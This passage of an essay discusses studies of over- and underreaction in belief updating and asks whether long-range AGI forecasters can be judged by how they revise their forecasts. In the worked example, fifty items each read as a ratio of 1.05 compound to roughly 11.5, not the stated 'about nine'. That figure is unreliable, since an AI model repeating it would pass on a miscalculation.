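Whether people overreact or underreact also depends on how strong the evidence is. In the card experiment, Augenblick and colleagues told 500 participants that a computer had picked one of two decks with equal probability, showed them a card from it and asked which deck it was. The researchers varied the mix of suits to make the card almost useless or nearly decisive. Participants treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting where the card pointed to the right deck 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

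According to their fitted curve, participants would treat a ratio of 10 as about 5, and a ratio of 1.02 as about 1.05. The second error is small, but it compounds over many news items. Fifty independent items with a ratio of 1.02 each together justify a factor of 2.7, but a reader who overreacts to each one separately by the same amount would reach a factor of about nine. A sensible precaution is to let minor news accumulate for a few months and then estimate one ratio for all of it.

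The pattern also appeared outside the card game. Five hundred basketball fans overreacted to baskets early in a hypothetical game, when one basket matters little, and underreacted to baskets near the end. Prices in betting markets and of S&P 500 options moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. Most forecast dates for AGI are far off too. The pattern isn't universal, though. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) proposes a model, supported by experiments, in which people who neglect several features of the evidence can overreact to both strong and weak evidence.

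These habits may not transfer to AGI forecasts. Tournament forecasters could learn from the scores they saw throughout each season, and participants in the card experiment made smaller errors as they gained experience. But someone who forecast AGI in 2022 may wait decades for a result. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, whose data arrive in a few very informative steps. AI may be closer to drug trials, because a single release or report sometimes settles a question that forecasters had argued about for years.

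Atanasov and colleagues suggest using revision habits to identify good forecasters on long-range questions, when no record of accuracy exists. This would be risky for AGI. In the tournament, small revisions correlated with accuracy because the first forecasts were good. Nobody can yet check whether anyone's first AGI forecast was good, so a person who moves their date by a few months each year may be well calibrated or just stubborn.
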